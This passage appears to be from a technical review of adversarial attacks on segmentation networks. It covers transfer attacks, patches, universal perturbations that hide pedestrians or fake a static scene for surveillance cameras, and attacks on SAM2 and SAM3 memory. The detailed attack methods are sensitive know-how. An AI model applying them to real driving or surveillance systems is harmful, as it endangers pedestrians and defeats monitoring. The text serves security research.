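An ensemble takes more memory and computation than a single surrogate. In October 2025, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SegTrans*, proposed to get variety from the image instead. Their attack divides the image into 16 cells, keeps one 32×32 square at a random position in each, and blackens everything else. It makes five such copies per iteration and raises the sum of their losses:

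Σ_j L_CE(f((x + δ) ⊙ m_j), y)

where the mask m_j is 1 inside the squares of copy j and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Blackened pixels have zero gradient, so each copy can only change the perturbation inside its own squares. In a 512 × 512 image, these cover about 6% of the pixels.

SegTrans, like EroSeg, starts from the idea that context helps segmentation networks correct errors. For example, a rider helps a network recognise a motorcycle. Networks differ in how they use context, so a perturbation computed on the whole scene may depend too heavily on how the surrogate uses context. Hiding most of the scene should reduce this dependence.

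Song and colleagues tested four segmentation designs with three backbones each, in every combination of surrogate and target, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. In one PASCAL VOC test, the surrogate was an FCN with ResNet-50 and the target was DeepLabV3+ with ResNet-101. The target's mIoU was 75.6% on clean images, 37.7% under PGD, 25.7% under Cai and colleagues' attack and 13.0% under SegTrans. Gaussian noise, used as a control, lowered mIoU by only 2.5 points. Across 12 such comparisons, SegTrans lowered mIoU by an average of 8.5 points more than Cai's attack. However, Cai's attack normally uses several surrogates, and Song and colleagues list only one for each of its scores.

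The perturbations also differed in size. SegTrans images had a peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of similarity to the original, of 30.6 decibels, compared with about 37.7 for PGD and Cai's attack. By the usual definition, these figures correspond to root-mean-square changes of about 7.6 and 3.3 brightness steps. All three attacks stay within the limit of 8, but SegTrans changes most colour values by nearly that much. MI-FGSM, an iterative attack with momentum, also made larger changes than PGD, at about 6.3 steps, and transferred better. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of SegTrans's masks from that of its larger perturbations.

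Song and colleagues describe the drop in mIoU as over 50 points across 288 settings. This can only be true on average, because some drops in their results are as small as 25 points. The next table shows the mIoU of DeepLabV3+ with ResNet-101 on PASCAL VOC after SegTrans attacks computed on each of the 12 networks.

| Surrogate's design | MobileNet backbone | ResNet-50 backbone | ResNet-101 backbone |
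|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | 40.6% | 13.0% | 2.1% |
| PSPNet | 41.9% | 17.5% | 16.1% |
| DeepLabV1 | 37.6% | 14.1% | 2.3% |
| DeepLabV3+ | 50.7% | 16.8% | 5.1% (white-box) |

The least effective surrogate combined the target's segmentation design with a MobileNet backbone. The most effective was an FCN with the target's backbone, which worked even better than using the target itself as the surrogate. The segmentation design also matters, since PSPNet was only slightly more effective with the target's backbone. The backbone had less influence on Cityscapes, where FCN surrogates with MobileNet and ResNet-101 backbones left the corresponding target with 16.3% and 2.4%, respectively.

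### Patches that work on only one network

Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, found almost no transfer between networks. They optimised one patch for each of seven networks on randomly scaled, cropped and flipped Cityscapes training images, then pasted each patch into the centre of the validation images. Six of the networks are convolutional and designed to run in real time, and the seventh, SegFormer, is a transformer. Each patch measured 200 × 200 pixels, or 1.9% of the image, and was optimised with a loss that counted only correctly classified pixels.

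This table gives the mIoU of each network under a random patch, its own patch and the patches optimised for the other six networks.

| Network | Random patch | Own patch | Other six patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-L | 89.96% | 79.14% | 89.82–89.97% |
| PIDNet-M | 86.19% | 73.16% | 86.13–86.24% |
| PIDNet-S | 86.52% | 77.91% | 86.29–86.52% |
| ICNet | 65.55% | 62.04% | 65.38–65.55% |
| BiSeNetV1 | 71.10% | 65.05% | 71.15–71.35% |
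| BiSeNetV2 | 68.44% | 29.91% | 68.44–68.58% |
| SegFormer | 81.18% | 44.91% | 80.97–81.11% |

In the 42 pairings of a patch with a network it was not made for, mIoU stayed within 0.25 points of the random-patch score, and the largest difference was an increase. Some patches, such as ICNet's, were weak even on their own network. But the patch made for BiSeNetV2 lowered that network's mIoU by 38.5 points and still had practically no effect on the others.

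The PIDNet scores with a random patch are suspiciously high. They are 6 to 9 points above the scores on clean validation images in *PIDNet* (Xu, Xiong and Bhattacharyya, 2022), which lists 78.8%, 79.9% and 80.9% for the small, medium and large versions. Shekhar and colleagues may have averaged mIoU differently, but they cite a paper on evaluation metrics without giving a formula. They may also have used the wrong weights. The PIDNet repository offers separate weights for the validation and test sets, and its settings for the test set include the validation images in training. If Shekhar and colleagues used the test weights, the PIDNets had been trained on the evaluation images and their correct labels.

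Either explanation would mean that the absolute scores cannot be compared with those from other studies, but neither seems likely to have caused the lack of transfer, because the random and optimised patches presumably went through the same evaluation and the other four networks show the same pattern as the PIDNets.

The result doesn't contradict the successful transfer experiments, because the attacks are different. The attacks of Cai and Song compute a new perturbation for each image and alter the whole image, while Shekhar's patches cover a small area and have to work on every image. In the examples Shekhar and colleagues show, patches for convolutional networks mostly caused errors nearby, but the patch for SegFormer also caused errors far away.

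### Why perturbations depend on the surrogate

Perturbations may transfer poorly because they overfit to the surrogate, as a network can overfit to its training images. The gains from ensembles fit this explanation. So does a test of SegTrans with up to 50 iterations, in which it transferred best after 10. White-box attacks, by contrast, can keep improving for hundreds of steps. However, overfitting mainly describes the failure and doesn't identify which features of the surrogate the perturbation depends on.

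Song and colleagues suggest that networks differ in their receptive fields and in the regions they attend to. As evidence, they show heat maps in which four networks respond to different parts of the same image. They also found that attacks worked better after they removed the background around objects, as expected if context helps to correct errors. But an object on a blank background is an unusual input, and that alone may make the network easier to attack. None of these experiments varies the receptive field or attention while keeping the rest of the network the same.

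The evidence that a shared backbone helps transfer is stronger. The experiments with DAG, the ensemble attack and SegTrans all include comparisons that change the backbone but keep the segmentation design, and transfer usually weakens considerably. But networks with the same backbone often start from the same pre-trained weights, so these comparisons may partly measure the effect of shared weights. Patches made against one PIDNet did not transfer to others in the family, which are closely related in design but differ in size and each have their own pre-trained weights. Training identical backbones from different starting weights could separate the two factors, but none of these studies reports such an experiment.

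### Failed transfer is not robustness

A failed transfer test, like a failed white-box search, doesn't rule out that other perturbations would succeed. In Shekhar's experiments, six patches made for other networks didn't affect BiSeNetV2, but a patch made for BiSeNetV2 cut its mIoU by more than half. Similarly, when perturbations made for the image model SAM fail on its video successor, SAM2, other perturbations might still work on SAM2.

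A stronger transfer attack can also expose the weakness without access to the target network. *OmniPatch* (Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues, March 2026) optimised a patch of the same size on SegFormer, then on SegFormer and PIDNet-S together. An extra loss term rewards agreement between the two networks' gradients, so that a change to the patch is more likely to harm both. The patch was placed on or near poles, the class SegFormer was least certain about.

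| Target | No patch | Random patch | Shekhar's PIDNet-S patch | OmniPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-M | 86.8% | 86.2% | 86.2% | 73.9% |
| PIDNet-L | 90.4% | 90.0% | 89.8% | 75.3% |
| BiSeNetV1 | 71.5% | 70.6% | 71.2% | 64.1% |
| BiSeNetV2 | 69.1% | 68.5% | 68.5% | 60.4% |

The PIDNet-S patch had barely affected PIDNet-L, but the new one lowered its score by almost 15 points relative to a random patch. Aggarwal and colleagues changed the surrogates, the loss and the placement together, so the table can't show how much each change contributed. In their further tests, placing the patch on uncertain regions worked better than placing it in the centre or at random.

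The control may not account for this placement, because the PIDNets' random-patch scores almost exactly match Shekhar's, which suggests that the random patch was in the centre. A random patch over a pole could do more damage by hiding the pole. But poles are one of 19 classes, so losing them completely would lower mIoU by at most 5.3 points, much less than PIDNet-L's loss.

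## One perturbation for many frames: networks that read each image alone

Any image segmentation network can process video one frame at a time, so that its output for each frame depends on that frame alone. (Some video models also store features of earlier frames, which changes the problem.) An attacker who controls the video stream could compute a new perturbation for every frame, but this is too slow for a live camera. *Stereopagnosia* (2020), which attacks networks that estimate depth from two cameras, reports that iterative attacks took about 29 seconds on average. A camera at 30 frames per second records about 870 frames in that time. The attacker can instead compute one perturbation in advance and add it to every frame.

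### Why a perturbation fades on the next frame

The perturbation stays at the same pixel positions while the scene moves. If a car moves 10 pixels to the right, the changes the attacker placed on its left edge lie on the road behind it. The gradient the attacker followed has also changed.

A single sign step shows how much this matters. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the loss on two consecutive frames, and let the attacker compute δ = ε · sign(g₁) on the first. If the loss is roughly linear over such a small change, adding δ to the second frame raises its loss by

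δ · g₂ = ε · ‖g₂‖₁ · (2a − 1)

Here ‖g₂‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the second gradient, and a is the share of that sum that comes from colour values where both gradients have the same sign. If the frames are identical, a is 1 and the perturbation has its full effect. Half of the effect remains at a = 0.75, and at a = 0.5 the perturbation does no more than random signs would.

If the whole picture shifted by 10 pixels and the network treated every position alike, the gradient would also shift by 10 pixels, and shifting the perturbation the same way would restore its effect. *Hiding Faces in Plain Sight* (2024) uses this idea to stop detectors from finding faces in videos. It computes a perturbation on one frame and moves it to the neighbouring frames along the optical flow. In real scenes, moving the perturbation restores its effect imperfectly because objects change size and uncover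 new background, and errors in the estimated flow leave artefacts.

How quickly the effect fades depends on the video. In *Breaking Temporal Consistency*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2023) found that an image classifier computes very similar internal features for neighbouring frames of a video. This suggests that an attack might carry over for a few frames, but frames with similar features can still differ in the signs of many gradient values. *Stereopagnosia* offers more direct evidence, because it applied perturbations made for one pair of images to the pair taken at the next time step. The perturbations kept their effect where the same structures were still in view, and lost it where there was large motion, one object hid another, or new structures appeared. However, stereo networks find depth by matching two images, so segmentation networks may behave differently.

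### Averaging the gradient over many images

A universal perturbation avoids relying on any one frame. For m training images x_k, the attacker solves

minimise over Ξ: (1/m) Σ_k L(f(x_k + Ξ), y_k), subject to ‖Ξ‖∞ ≤ ε

where Ξ is the shared perturbation and y_k is the false class map that the attacker wants for image k. For an untargeted attack, y_k is the correct class map and the attacker maximises the sum instead. The update is the same as in PGD except that it averages the gradients before taking the sign:

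Ξ ← Clip_ε { Ξ − α · sign[ (1/m) Σ_k ∇ₓ L(f(x_k + Ξ), y_k) ] }

Suppose the gradients for one colour value are 3, −1 and −1 in three images. Their average is positive, so the attacker lowers the value. This helps the attack on the first image but hinders it on the other two, where raising the value would have helped. A shared perturbation can therefore never achieve a better average loss than separate perturbations, each optimal for its own image. But it may also work on images the attacker has never seen.

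If the gradients of different images were independent, the average of m of them would shrink in proportion to 1/√m. A sign step fitted to 1,700 images would then have only about 2.4% of the first-order effect on each image that a step fitted to that image alone would have, and it would have no systematic effect on a new image. Universal perturbations can work only because some changes to the input push the network in the same direction across many scenes.

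### Metzen's false street scene

Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, showed that a single perturbation can mislead a segmentation network on many images. They had not assumed this would be possible, because one pattern has to mislead many output pixels with overlapping receptive fields. They attacked FCN-8s, the version of Shelhamer's network with the finest grid, which scored 64.8% mIoU on clean Cityscapes images at half resolution. They fitted each perturbation to training images in 60 iterations, with a step size of one brightness level, then added it unchanged to the 500 validation images. During fitting, they set the loss to zero at any pixel already assigned its target class with a confidence above 0.75, so that the fitting concentrated on the remaining pixels.

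The first experiment used a static target, meaning that the attack aimed to make the network output the same false scene whatever the camera saw. Metzen and colleagues were thinking of a fixed surveillance camera, where an attacker could record the class map of an empty shop and make the network repeat it during a burglary. Cityscapes has no fixed cameras, so they set a harder task and used the class map of one street in Mönchengladbach as the target for every image in the dataset.

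The second experiment used a dynamic target, which suits a moving camera. The target for each image is the network's normal class map with the people removed. As in the single-image attack by Fischer and colleagues, each person pixel takes the class of the nearest non-person pixel. Metzen and colleagues fitted the perturbation to 1,700 training images that contained pedestrians.

The table gives the results by budget. Success with the static target is the share of pixels that received the target class. "People hidden" is the share of pixels that the network labelled as people before the attack but not after it.

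| Budget | Static target, training images | Static target, unseen images | People hidden, training images | People hidden, unseen images | Background preserved, unseen images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 60.9% | 60.9% | 40% | 34% | 94% |
| 5/255 | 82.0% | 80.3% | 93% | 81% | 85% |
| 10/255 | 92.7% | 91.0% | 100% | 92% | 86% |
| 20/255 | 97.2% | 96.3% | 100% | 93% | 87% |

The static perturbation works almost as well on unseen images as on training images. Metzen and colleagues attribute this to the large training set of 2,975 images and to the consistent target, which pushes the perturbation in the same direction for every image. The result at 2/255 is hard to interpret because street scenes share a layout, with road at the bottom and buildings at the sides. Many pixels would match the Mönchengladbach map without any attack, but Metzen and colleagues don't report how many.

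The dynamic target is harder because the required output differs from image to image. The perturbation can't encode where people are in a scene the attacker hasn't seen, so it has to suppress the person class wherever it appears. At 10/255, it hid every person pixel in the training images but left 8% visible in the unseen ones, a sign of overfitting. It also changed the class of about one in seven background pixels, and Metzen and colleagues concede that someone who looked closely at the class map would probably become suspicious.

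People cover a small part of most street scenes, so optimizing an unweighted loss mainly preserves the background. The resulting perturbation preserved 96% of background pixels but hid only 41% of person pixels. Metzen and colleagues therefore weighted person pixels by ω and the rest by 1 − ω. Setting ω to 0.9 hid 70% of person pixels, and 0.99 hid 83%. They settled on 0.9999, which makes each person pixel count 9,999 times as much as a background pixel.

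Comparing the unweighted result with Fischer's perturbations for individual images gives a rough idea of how much weaker an attack becomes when one perturbation must work on many images. At about the same budget, Fischer's perturbations hid more than twice the share of person pixels and preserved slightly more of the background.

### Periodic tiles

A perturbation for a 1024 × 512 pixel image has about 1.6 million adjustable values, far more than the number of training images. To limit overfitting, Metzen and colleagues optimised a smaller tile and repeated it across the image. Each update then averages the gradient over the copies of the tile as well as over the training images. A 512 × 512 pixel tile fits into the image twice, which halves the number of adjustable values.

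Smaller tiles hid more people in unseen images but preserved less of the background. They also preserved less of it in the training images, so they were probably too simple to both hide people and preserve the background. Using more training images also helped to hide people in unseen scenes. Metzen and colleagues used the 512-pixel tile for their main dynamic experiments and no tiling for the static target, where overfitting was not a problem.

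Tiling might also help on video, since the same pattern covers a pedestrian who walks from one tile to the next. Metzen and colleagues did not test this.

### What the pattern contains

The static perturbation looks like a faint drawing of the false scene it is meant to produce. Buildings and fences in that scene correspond to horizontal and vertical edges in the pattern. Given the pattern alone, the network produced nearly the same false scene. Metzen and colleagues suggest that the attack exploits the network's tolerance of low contrast. A network that recognises a building in fog may also recognise one faintly overlaid on another picture.

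Later work on image classifiers is consistent with this. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (2025) finds that a single universal perturbation contains varied semantic features in different regions, as a photograph does. This would explain why movement in the scene affects a universal perturbation less than it affects one fitted to a single frame, which depends more on the objects and edges underneath it.

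The Cityscapes perturbations also worked on CamVid, another dataset of street scenes, without refitting. The static one gave 78% of pixels their target class, and the dynamic one hid 84.5% of person pixels and preserved 79.6% of the background. On PSPNet, the static perturbation lowered mIoU from 75.8% to 8.8%, but the output overlapped with the false scene by only 9.5%, so the perturbation disrupted the second network without controlling its output. Metzen and colleagues did not test random noise of the same size on PSPNet. In Song's later transfer experiments, Gaussian noise at a similar budget lowered another network's score by only 2.5 points, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the 67-point drop on PSPNet.

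### Universal perturbations against SAM3

The most recent tests attack SAM3, a 2025 model from the Segment Anything series. Given a noun phrase such as "yellow taxi", it outlines every matching object instead of assigning a class to every pixel. It keeps a memory when processing video but not when processing single images.

SAM3 proposes candidate masks and gives each one a score:

score = (probability that the candidate matches) × (probability that the concept is present in the image)

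In the standard setting, the model keeps only masks that score above 0.5, where the score is the match probability multiplied by the presence probability. It keeps a candidate with a match probability of 0.9 if the presence probability is 0.8 (a score of 0.72) but drops it if the presence probability falls to 0.5 (a score of 0.45). All candidates share the same presence probability, so lowering it can remove every mask at once.

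Wang, Zhang and Yang fitted one perturbation to 100 images with up to four phrases each in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (August 2026). Their loss lowers the scores, shrinks and displaces the masks, and pushes the image features away from their clean values. At 8/255, the perturbation reduced mask average precision (AP) from 59.4% to 18.7% on unseen images from five datasets. AP is high when a model finds the right objects and outlines them accurately.

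AP depended strongly on the budget, falling from 56.7% at 4/255 to 5.8% at 16/255. The choice of loss mattered just as much. Wang and colleagues refitted several older attacks with the same images and budget, and DarkSAM, designed for the first SAM, left AP at 59.5%. This result also serves as a control, showing that a patterned change of up to 8/255 need not do any damage. Another older attack, GRAT, lowered AP to 21.8%, close to the new attack's result.

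Although the presence probability is a shared factor, attacking it alone barely worked, leaving AP at 57.3%. Attacking only the match probabilities reduced AP to 37.5%, and attacking the product of the two had the full effect.

Training on more phrases per image made the perturbation stronger on unseen images. AP fell to 46.0% with one phrase per image and to 18.7% with four. Each extra phrase adds another term to the average loss, which weakens the perturbation's effect on any one phrase, but with so few training images, the better generalization evidently outweighed this.

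Wang and colleagues also retrained SAM3's output layers on perturbed images. The retrained model had an AP of 20.8% under the original perturbation and 32.3% under a new one fitted to it. The search for the new perturbation must have missed stronger ones, because the original lowered AP further. An attacker could keep using the original, so 20.8% is the better estimate of what the defence achieved.

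A month later, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) attacked SAM3 and two variants in *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*. Their perturbation also has to work when the user marks an object with a point or a box instead of a phrase. At each stage, they look for the prompts that make the model most confident and fit the perturbation to those, because optimizing the average over all prompts could improve the attack on easy prompts while it still fails on hard ones. On single images with text prompts, the attack reduced the three models' average mIoU from 78.4% to 4.0%, and SAM3's from 87.5% to 0.1%.

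### AdvIT and separately attacked frames

*AdvIT* (Xiao, Deng and colleagues, 2019) uses the fragility of single-frame perturbations to detect them. The method estimates the optical flow between an earlier frame and the current one, then moves the earlier frame's pixels along it to predict the current frame. The network segments both the real frame and this prediction, called a pseudo frame. On clean video, the two class maps should nearly agree, so a large disagreement indicates an attack.

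For the segmentation tests, Xiao and colleagues attacked each frame separately with DAG or with Houdini, another attack that can target segmentation. They used three kinds of false class map:

- the network's own output with every class replaced by another;
- 19 stripes, one for each class;
- the text "ICCV 2019" written across the image.

They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked frame shows more disagreement than a randomly chosen clean one. The AUC was 100% in every segmentation test, whether they used one, three or five earlier frames.

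When the earlier frames are clean, the pseudo frame contains no perturbation, so the network segments it normally and the result conflicts with the false class map. The tests in which the earlier frames were also attacked are more informative. If the network outputs stripes for both frames and the earlier perturbation still works after being moved along the flow, the pseudo frame should produce stripes too, and the detector should find little disagreement. Perfect detection in these tests therefore means that the earlier perturbation had lost at least part of its effect.

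Pseudo frames predicted from one frame earlier had a root-mean-square error of 0.045, or about 11 of 255 brightness steps if pixel values run from 0 to 1. This much error evidently disrupts finely tuned perturbations more than it disrupts clean segmentations. Detection of segmentation attacks stayed at 100% even when Xiao and colleagues added noise to the flow and the error rose to 0.16.

This seems to conflict with *Hiding Faces in Plain Sight*, which assumes that a perturbation can be moved along the flow and still work. But that attack only has to make a detector miss a face, whereas the attacks on segmentation had to impose a complete false class map. Xiao's own results for object detection show that some perturbations partly survive. With a single earlier frame, AUC fell from 98.3% to 83.5% as the attack limit rose from 2 to 32 brightness steps.

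Xiao and colleagues also report that detection worked almost as well against an attacker who knew about the detector. This attacker added a term to the attack loss so that the pseudo frame would also produce the false class map, but changed only the current frame. The pseudo frame takes all its pixels from an earlier frame, so the attacker could influence it only by distorting the estimated flow. An attacker who optimised the earlier frames at the same time would have much more control.

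Xiao's detection rates are for separately attacked frames, so they don't establish whether the detector would catch a fixed universal pattern. Under Metzen's static attack, every frame would carry the same pattern and produce the same false scene. With a fixed camera, the flow is close to zero over most of the image, so the pseudo frame would keep the pattern almost exactly in place. Both class maps would then show the false scene, and the detector would find them consistent. With a moving camera, the flow would distort the pattern, and detection might still work. Metzen's training doesn't prepare a perturbation for this distortion, because it varies the scene but keeps the pattern in one position.

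AdvIT also moves the perturbation along with the objects, whereas a reused perturbation stays in place as they move away. Its results therefore show that single-frame perturbations are fragile, but they don't measure how much damage an unchanged perturbation does to the next frame.

### Unseen images and consecutive frames

The image tests of universal perturbations measured success on separate still images. Both Wang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues also added their perturbations to consecutive video frames, but in SAM3's video mode, which has a memory. Among the tests of networks without memory, only *Stereopagnosia* applied an unchanged perturbation to the next moment of the same scene, and its networks estimated depth.

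| Study | Perturbation | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Metzen and colleagues | One for all images | False output on unseen Cityscapes and CamVid images |
| Wang and colleagues, image tests | One for all images | Mask AP on unseen images from five datasets |
| Zhou and colleagues, image tests | One for all images | mIoU on single images |
| Xiao and colleagues | A new one for each frame | Disagreement between a frame and its prediction from earlier frames |
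| *Stereopagnosia* | One for each stereo pair | Depth error on the next pair |

For a network without memory, a perturbation's success on still images helps predict its success on video. The network processes each frame separately, so the order of the frames doesn't affect its average score over a video. If Metzen's perturbation hides 92% of person pixels in unseen Cityscapes images, it should hide roughly the same share over a long drive through similar streets.

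The average doesn't show how the failures are spread over time. If an attack hides a pedestrian in 92% of frames and the failures are independent, the pedestrian still has a 57% chance of appearing at least once in ten frames, which might be enough for a braking system that reacts to a single sighting. But neighbouring frames look alike, so failures probably cluster. Some pedestrians would then stay visible for many frames in a row, and others would stay hidden throughout.

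The existing Cityscapes clips would allow a direct test. Most of their frames have no fine labels, but Metzen's measures don't need any, because they compare the network's output under attack with its output on the clean frame or with the attacker's target. A tester could fit one perturbation to the first frame of a clip and another to the training set, add each one separately and unchanged to the rest of the clip, and plot the damage frame by frame. Fitting a new perturbation to every frame would show the most an attacker could achieve. A perturbation fitted to a single frame of an unrelated clip would show how much damage remains once the scene has changed completely.

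## Video experiments: models that carry memory between frames

A network with memory uses earlier frames when it segments the current one. Memory can make the network harder to attack, because clean information from earlier frames may correct an error in the current one. It can also make an attack last longer, because corrupted memory may cause errors in many later frames. Experiments have found signs of both effects.

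### How SAM2 and SAM3 follow an object

*SAM 2* (Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that follows an object through a video after a user marks it with a click, a box or a mask. For each frame, the model outputs a mask that separates the object from the background. This task is called video object segmentation and, unlike semantic segmentation, doesn't involve assigning classes.

*Lean-SAM2* (2026) describes the process as a loop of reading, decoding and writing:

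1. The image encoder turns the frame into a grid of features.
2. On the first frame, the mask decoder combines these features with the user's prompt and outputs a mask.
3. The memory encoder shrinks the mask, adds it to the image features and stores the result in the memory bank.
4. On each later frame, the model compares the new features with the memory bank, mixes in the information that matches, and decodes a mask without a new prompt.
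5. The model stores a memory of this frame too, and discards the oldest of the recent ones.

The memory bank keeps the first frame for the whole video but otherwise only the six most recent frames (*A Distractor-Aware Memory for Visual Object Tracking with SAM2*, 2024). At 30 frames per second, those six frames cover a fifth of a second. The bank also holds object pointers, short vectors that summarise the object.

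Shen, Liu and Ding (2026), in *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation*, write step 4 in simplified form as

A = softmax(F Bᵀ) B + F

where F contains the features of the current frame and B the stored ones. Suppose that the bank has only two entries, one from the object and one from the background, and that a location in the new frame has a similarity of 2 to the first and 0 to the second. The softmax gives them weights of 88% and 12%, so the location receives mostly object information. If an attack lowers the first similarity to 0, the weights become equal and the memory no longer helps to find the object.

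SAM3 adds a detector that finds every object matching a phrase. A tracker with a memory like SAM2's then follows these objects, and the detector and tracker share an image encoder. On a single image, SAM2's memory is empty and the model works much like the original SAM, so still images are a useful control for claims about memory.

Most of the experiments use the J&F score, which averages the IoU of the mask (J) and the accuracy of its outline (F). Here it runs from 0 to 100.

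### Attacks on the first frame

The permanent memory of the first frame is an obvious target, and similar attacks existed before SAM2. Many older object trackers compared each frame with a template of the object taken from the first frame. *Temporally-Transferable Perturbations* (2020) introduced a generator that takes 8 milliseconds to produce a perturbation from this template, and the attacker reuses that perturbation on later frames. In 2023, two attacks on video object segmentation, VOSPGD and ARA-Attack, perturbed only the first frame. According to *Distractors are the Real Enemy* (Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues, 2026), VOSPGD stores the perturbed first frame in memory, then runs the model on the clean version of that frame to measure the damage. ARA-Attack concentrates on regions that are hard to segment.

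Early tests suggested that such attacks would not work well on SAM2. In *Vanish into Thin Air*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) first ran several attacks designed for SAM. With a budget of 10/255, one of these attacks, DarkSAM, lowered SAM's average score on two video datasets by 98.25% of its original value, but SAM2's by only 22.26%. Zhou and colleagues attributed this gap to the prompt, which SAM2 keeps using on later frames, and to the links between neighbouring frames.

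They then fitted a DarkSAM perturbation to the first frame and added it to all later frames, but it remained weak even at 32/255. Perturbing one randomly chosen middle frame also did little, although they show this with example masks instead of average scores. This is plausible because a single frame fills only one of the seven places in memory and leaves the queue after six more frames. Disrupting the features of several past frames did noticeably more damage.

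Memory probably explains only part of the gap between SAM and SAM2. In a later comparison, Zhou and colleagues refitted the DarkSAM attack to the smallest SAM2 model. With point prompts, average mIoU under attack was about 59% on video and 61% on still frames, compared with a clean average of more than 76% across models and tasks. The attack was therefore about as weak on still frames as on video, although SAM2 has no memory to correct errors on still frames. Zhou and colleagues also mention SAM2's newer architecture and more varied training data, which fit this result better than memory does.

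Gebremedhin and colleagues found that a stronger attack on the first frame works very well. They fitted a separate perturbation to each video and tested it on 100-frame clips with the large SAM2.1 model. The table gives J&F on DAVIS 2017, a standard set of short videos with precise masks.

| Attack | First frame only, 4/255 | Every frame, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 91.9 |
| DarkSAM | 61.5 | 77.4 |
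| UAP-SAM2 | 36.8 | 62.8 |
| VOSPGD | 19.4 | not tested |
| DistractAttack | 15.9 | 59.4 |

DistractAttack, their own method, follows a clean and an attacked copy of the video in parallel to find regions that the model might confuse with the object. The loss then lowers the mask on the object, raises it on these distractors and makes the object's features resemble those of the distractors. The first-frame version uses later frames to help identify distractors but does not alter them. These later frames are not essential, since the average score over four datasets was 22.0 when the attack used only the first frame and 19.6 when it used 20 frames.

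DarkSAM was the weaker attack in this test too, so the failure that Zhou and colleagues observed seems to reflect a weakness of DarkSAM more than of first-frame attacks in general. SAM2's memory can preserve an error through a whole clip of clean frames. On a separate set of object-tracking videos, DistractAttack's first-frame perturbation made SAM2 output an empty mask in 66% of the frames where the object was visible, and a mask in entirely the wrong place in another 9%.

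Perturbing only the first frame, at half the budget, does more damage than perturbing every frame. This may be because a perturbation for every frame has to work on many different images, and the search had only ten iterations. A fixed pattern on every frame may also alter the stored and current features in similar ways, so that they still match, whereas a pattern on only the first frame makes the memory differ from the later frames.

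### UAP-SAM2: three losses for every frame

A first-frame attack needs access to the start of a particular video. In October 2025, Zhou and colleagues proposed UAP-SAM2, which instead adds one universal perturbation to every frame of any video. The attack's loss has three equally weighted terms.

- The semantic confusion term uses cross-entropy to push object pixels towards the background. Pixels near the decision boundary get special attention because they are easiest to move.
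- The feature shift term moves the image encoder's output away from the features of the clean frame and towards those of frames from other videos. To represent the clean frame, it averages the features of several randomly altered copies.
- The memory misalignment term lowers the cosine similarity between the features of consecutive perturbed frames.

The signs in the paper's formulas are inconsistent. The first term matches its description if the attacker minimises it, but the other two match theirs only if the attacker maximises them. The implementation presumably corrects this.

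To avoid depending on one prompt, the attack also divides each frame into 256 regions and places a random prompt in each.

The third term is the one that addresses video directly. Let E be the image encoder and δ the perturbation. The attack tries to reduce

cos(E(x_(i+1) + δ), E(x_i + δ))

for each pair of neighbouring frames. SAM2 needs neighbouring frames to look alike, because it finds the object by matching new features to stored ones. Zhou and colleagues report that, under their attack, the similarity of the current frame to its neighbours and to the first frame kept falling as the video went on. They call this growing mismatch an avalanche effect. Some decline in similarity to the first frame would also occur in a clean video as the scene changes, so only the additional decline is due to the attack.

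The image encoder processes each frame separately, without using the memory bank. The third term therefore affects memory only indirectly, through the features the model later stores. Gebremedhin and colleagues make the same criticism and argue that an attack should follow the history that accumulates in memory.

On the smallest SAM2 model with point prompts, UAP-SAM2 lowered mIoU to 37.0% on YouTube-VOS, 42.5% on DAVIS and 33.7% on MOSE, a dataset with crowded scenes and frequent occlusion. The best competing attack on each dataset left mIoU at 42.6%, 52.3% and 50.8%, respectively. These scores come from 15-frame clips, but Zhou and colleagues found similar results when they used all the frames.

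Zhou and colleagues also state that their attack consistently damages video more than still images, and take this as evidence that it disrupts the links between frames. Their averages don't support this. The universal version did more damage on video in five of six comparisons, mostly by small margins, but a version that fits a new perturbation to each sample did more damage on still images in five of six.

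### AUV: corrupting memory and flattening features

Shen and colleagues argue that earlier attacks overlook the difference between the first frame and the rest. The model uses a prompt on the first frame to create its permanent memory, then depends on that memory in later frames, which have no prompt. In November 2026, they introduced AUV, a universal attack with a separate loss for each stage.

The first loss addresses the stored memory instead of the output mask. An empty mask doesn't guarantee an empty memory, because the memory encoder receives the values from before the model rounds them to object or background. If every object pixel has a probability of 0.4, the mask is empty, but the object still stands out from a background at 0.01. AUV therefore minimises

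L_init = D(Ẽ, E_∅) + exp(−10 · D(Ẽ, E))

where D is the mean squared difference between two sets of features. Ẽ is the memory of the perturbed first frame, E is the memory of the clean frame, and E_∅ is the memory that the clean frame would produce with an empty mask. The first term pulls the perturbed memory towards one without an object. The second pushes it away from the correct memory, and is 1 when the two are identical, 0.37 at a difference of 0.1 and under 0.01 at 0.5. Once the two memories are far apart, the second term has little further influence.

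The second loss acts on the features A from step 4, after the model has read from its memory. Normally, these features have high values around the object, which the decoder uses to draw the mask. AUV minimises their variance across the image. If one feature has the values 0, 0, 0 and 4 at four locations, its mean is 1 and its variance is 3. If all four values are 1, the variance is 0 and the feature no longer indicates where the object is. The model then stores a memory based on this poor output, which makes the next frame harder to segment too.

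Training starts with L_init alone on first frames, then continues on whole sequences, with L_init weighted at 0.1 on the first frame and the variance loss applied to every later frame. Shen and colleagues chose this order because training with both losses from the start was unstable. While the first memory is intact, it keeps supplying a strong signal about the object, which the variance loss has to counteract.

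AUV and the other attacks were trained on the YouTube-VOS training set with the same perturbation budget of 10/255, then tested on SAM3. The table gives the scores for three types of prompt. The MOSEv2 scores use a modified version of J&F.

| Attack | DAVIS17, mask | DAVIS17, point | DAVIS17, box | MOSEv2, mask | MOSEv2, point | MOSEv2, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2 | 72.1 | 89.1 | 60.3 | 55.8 | 58.9 |
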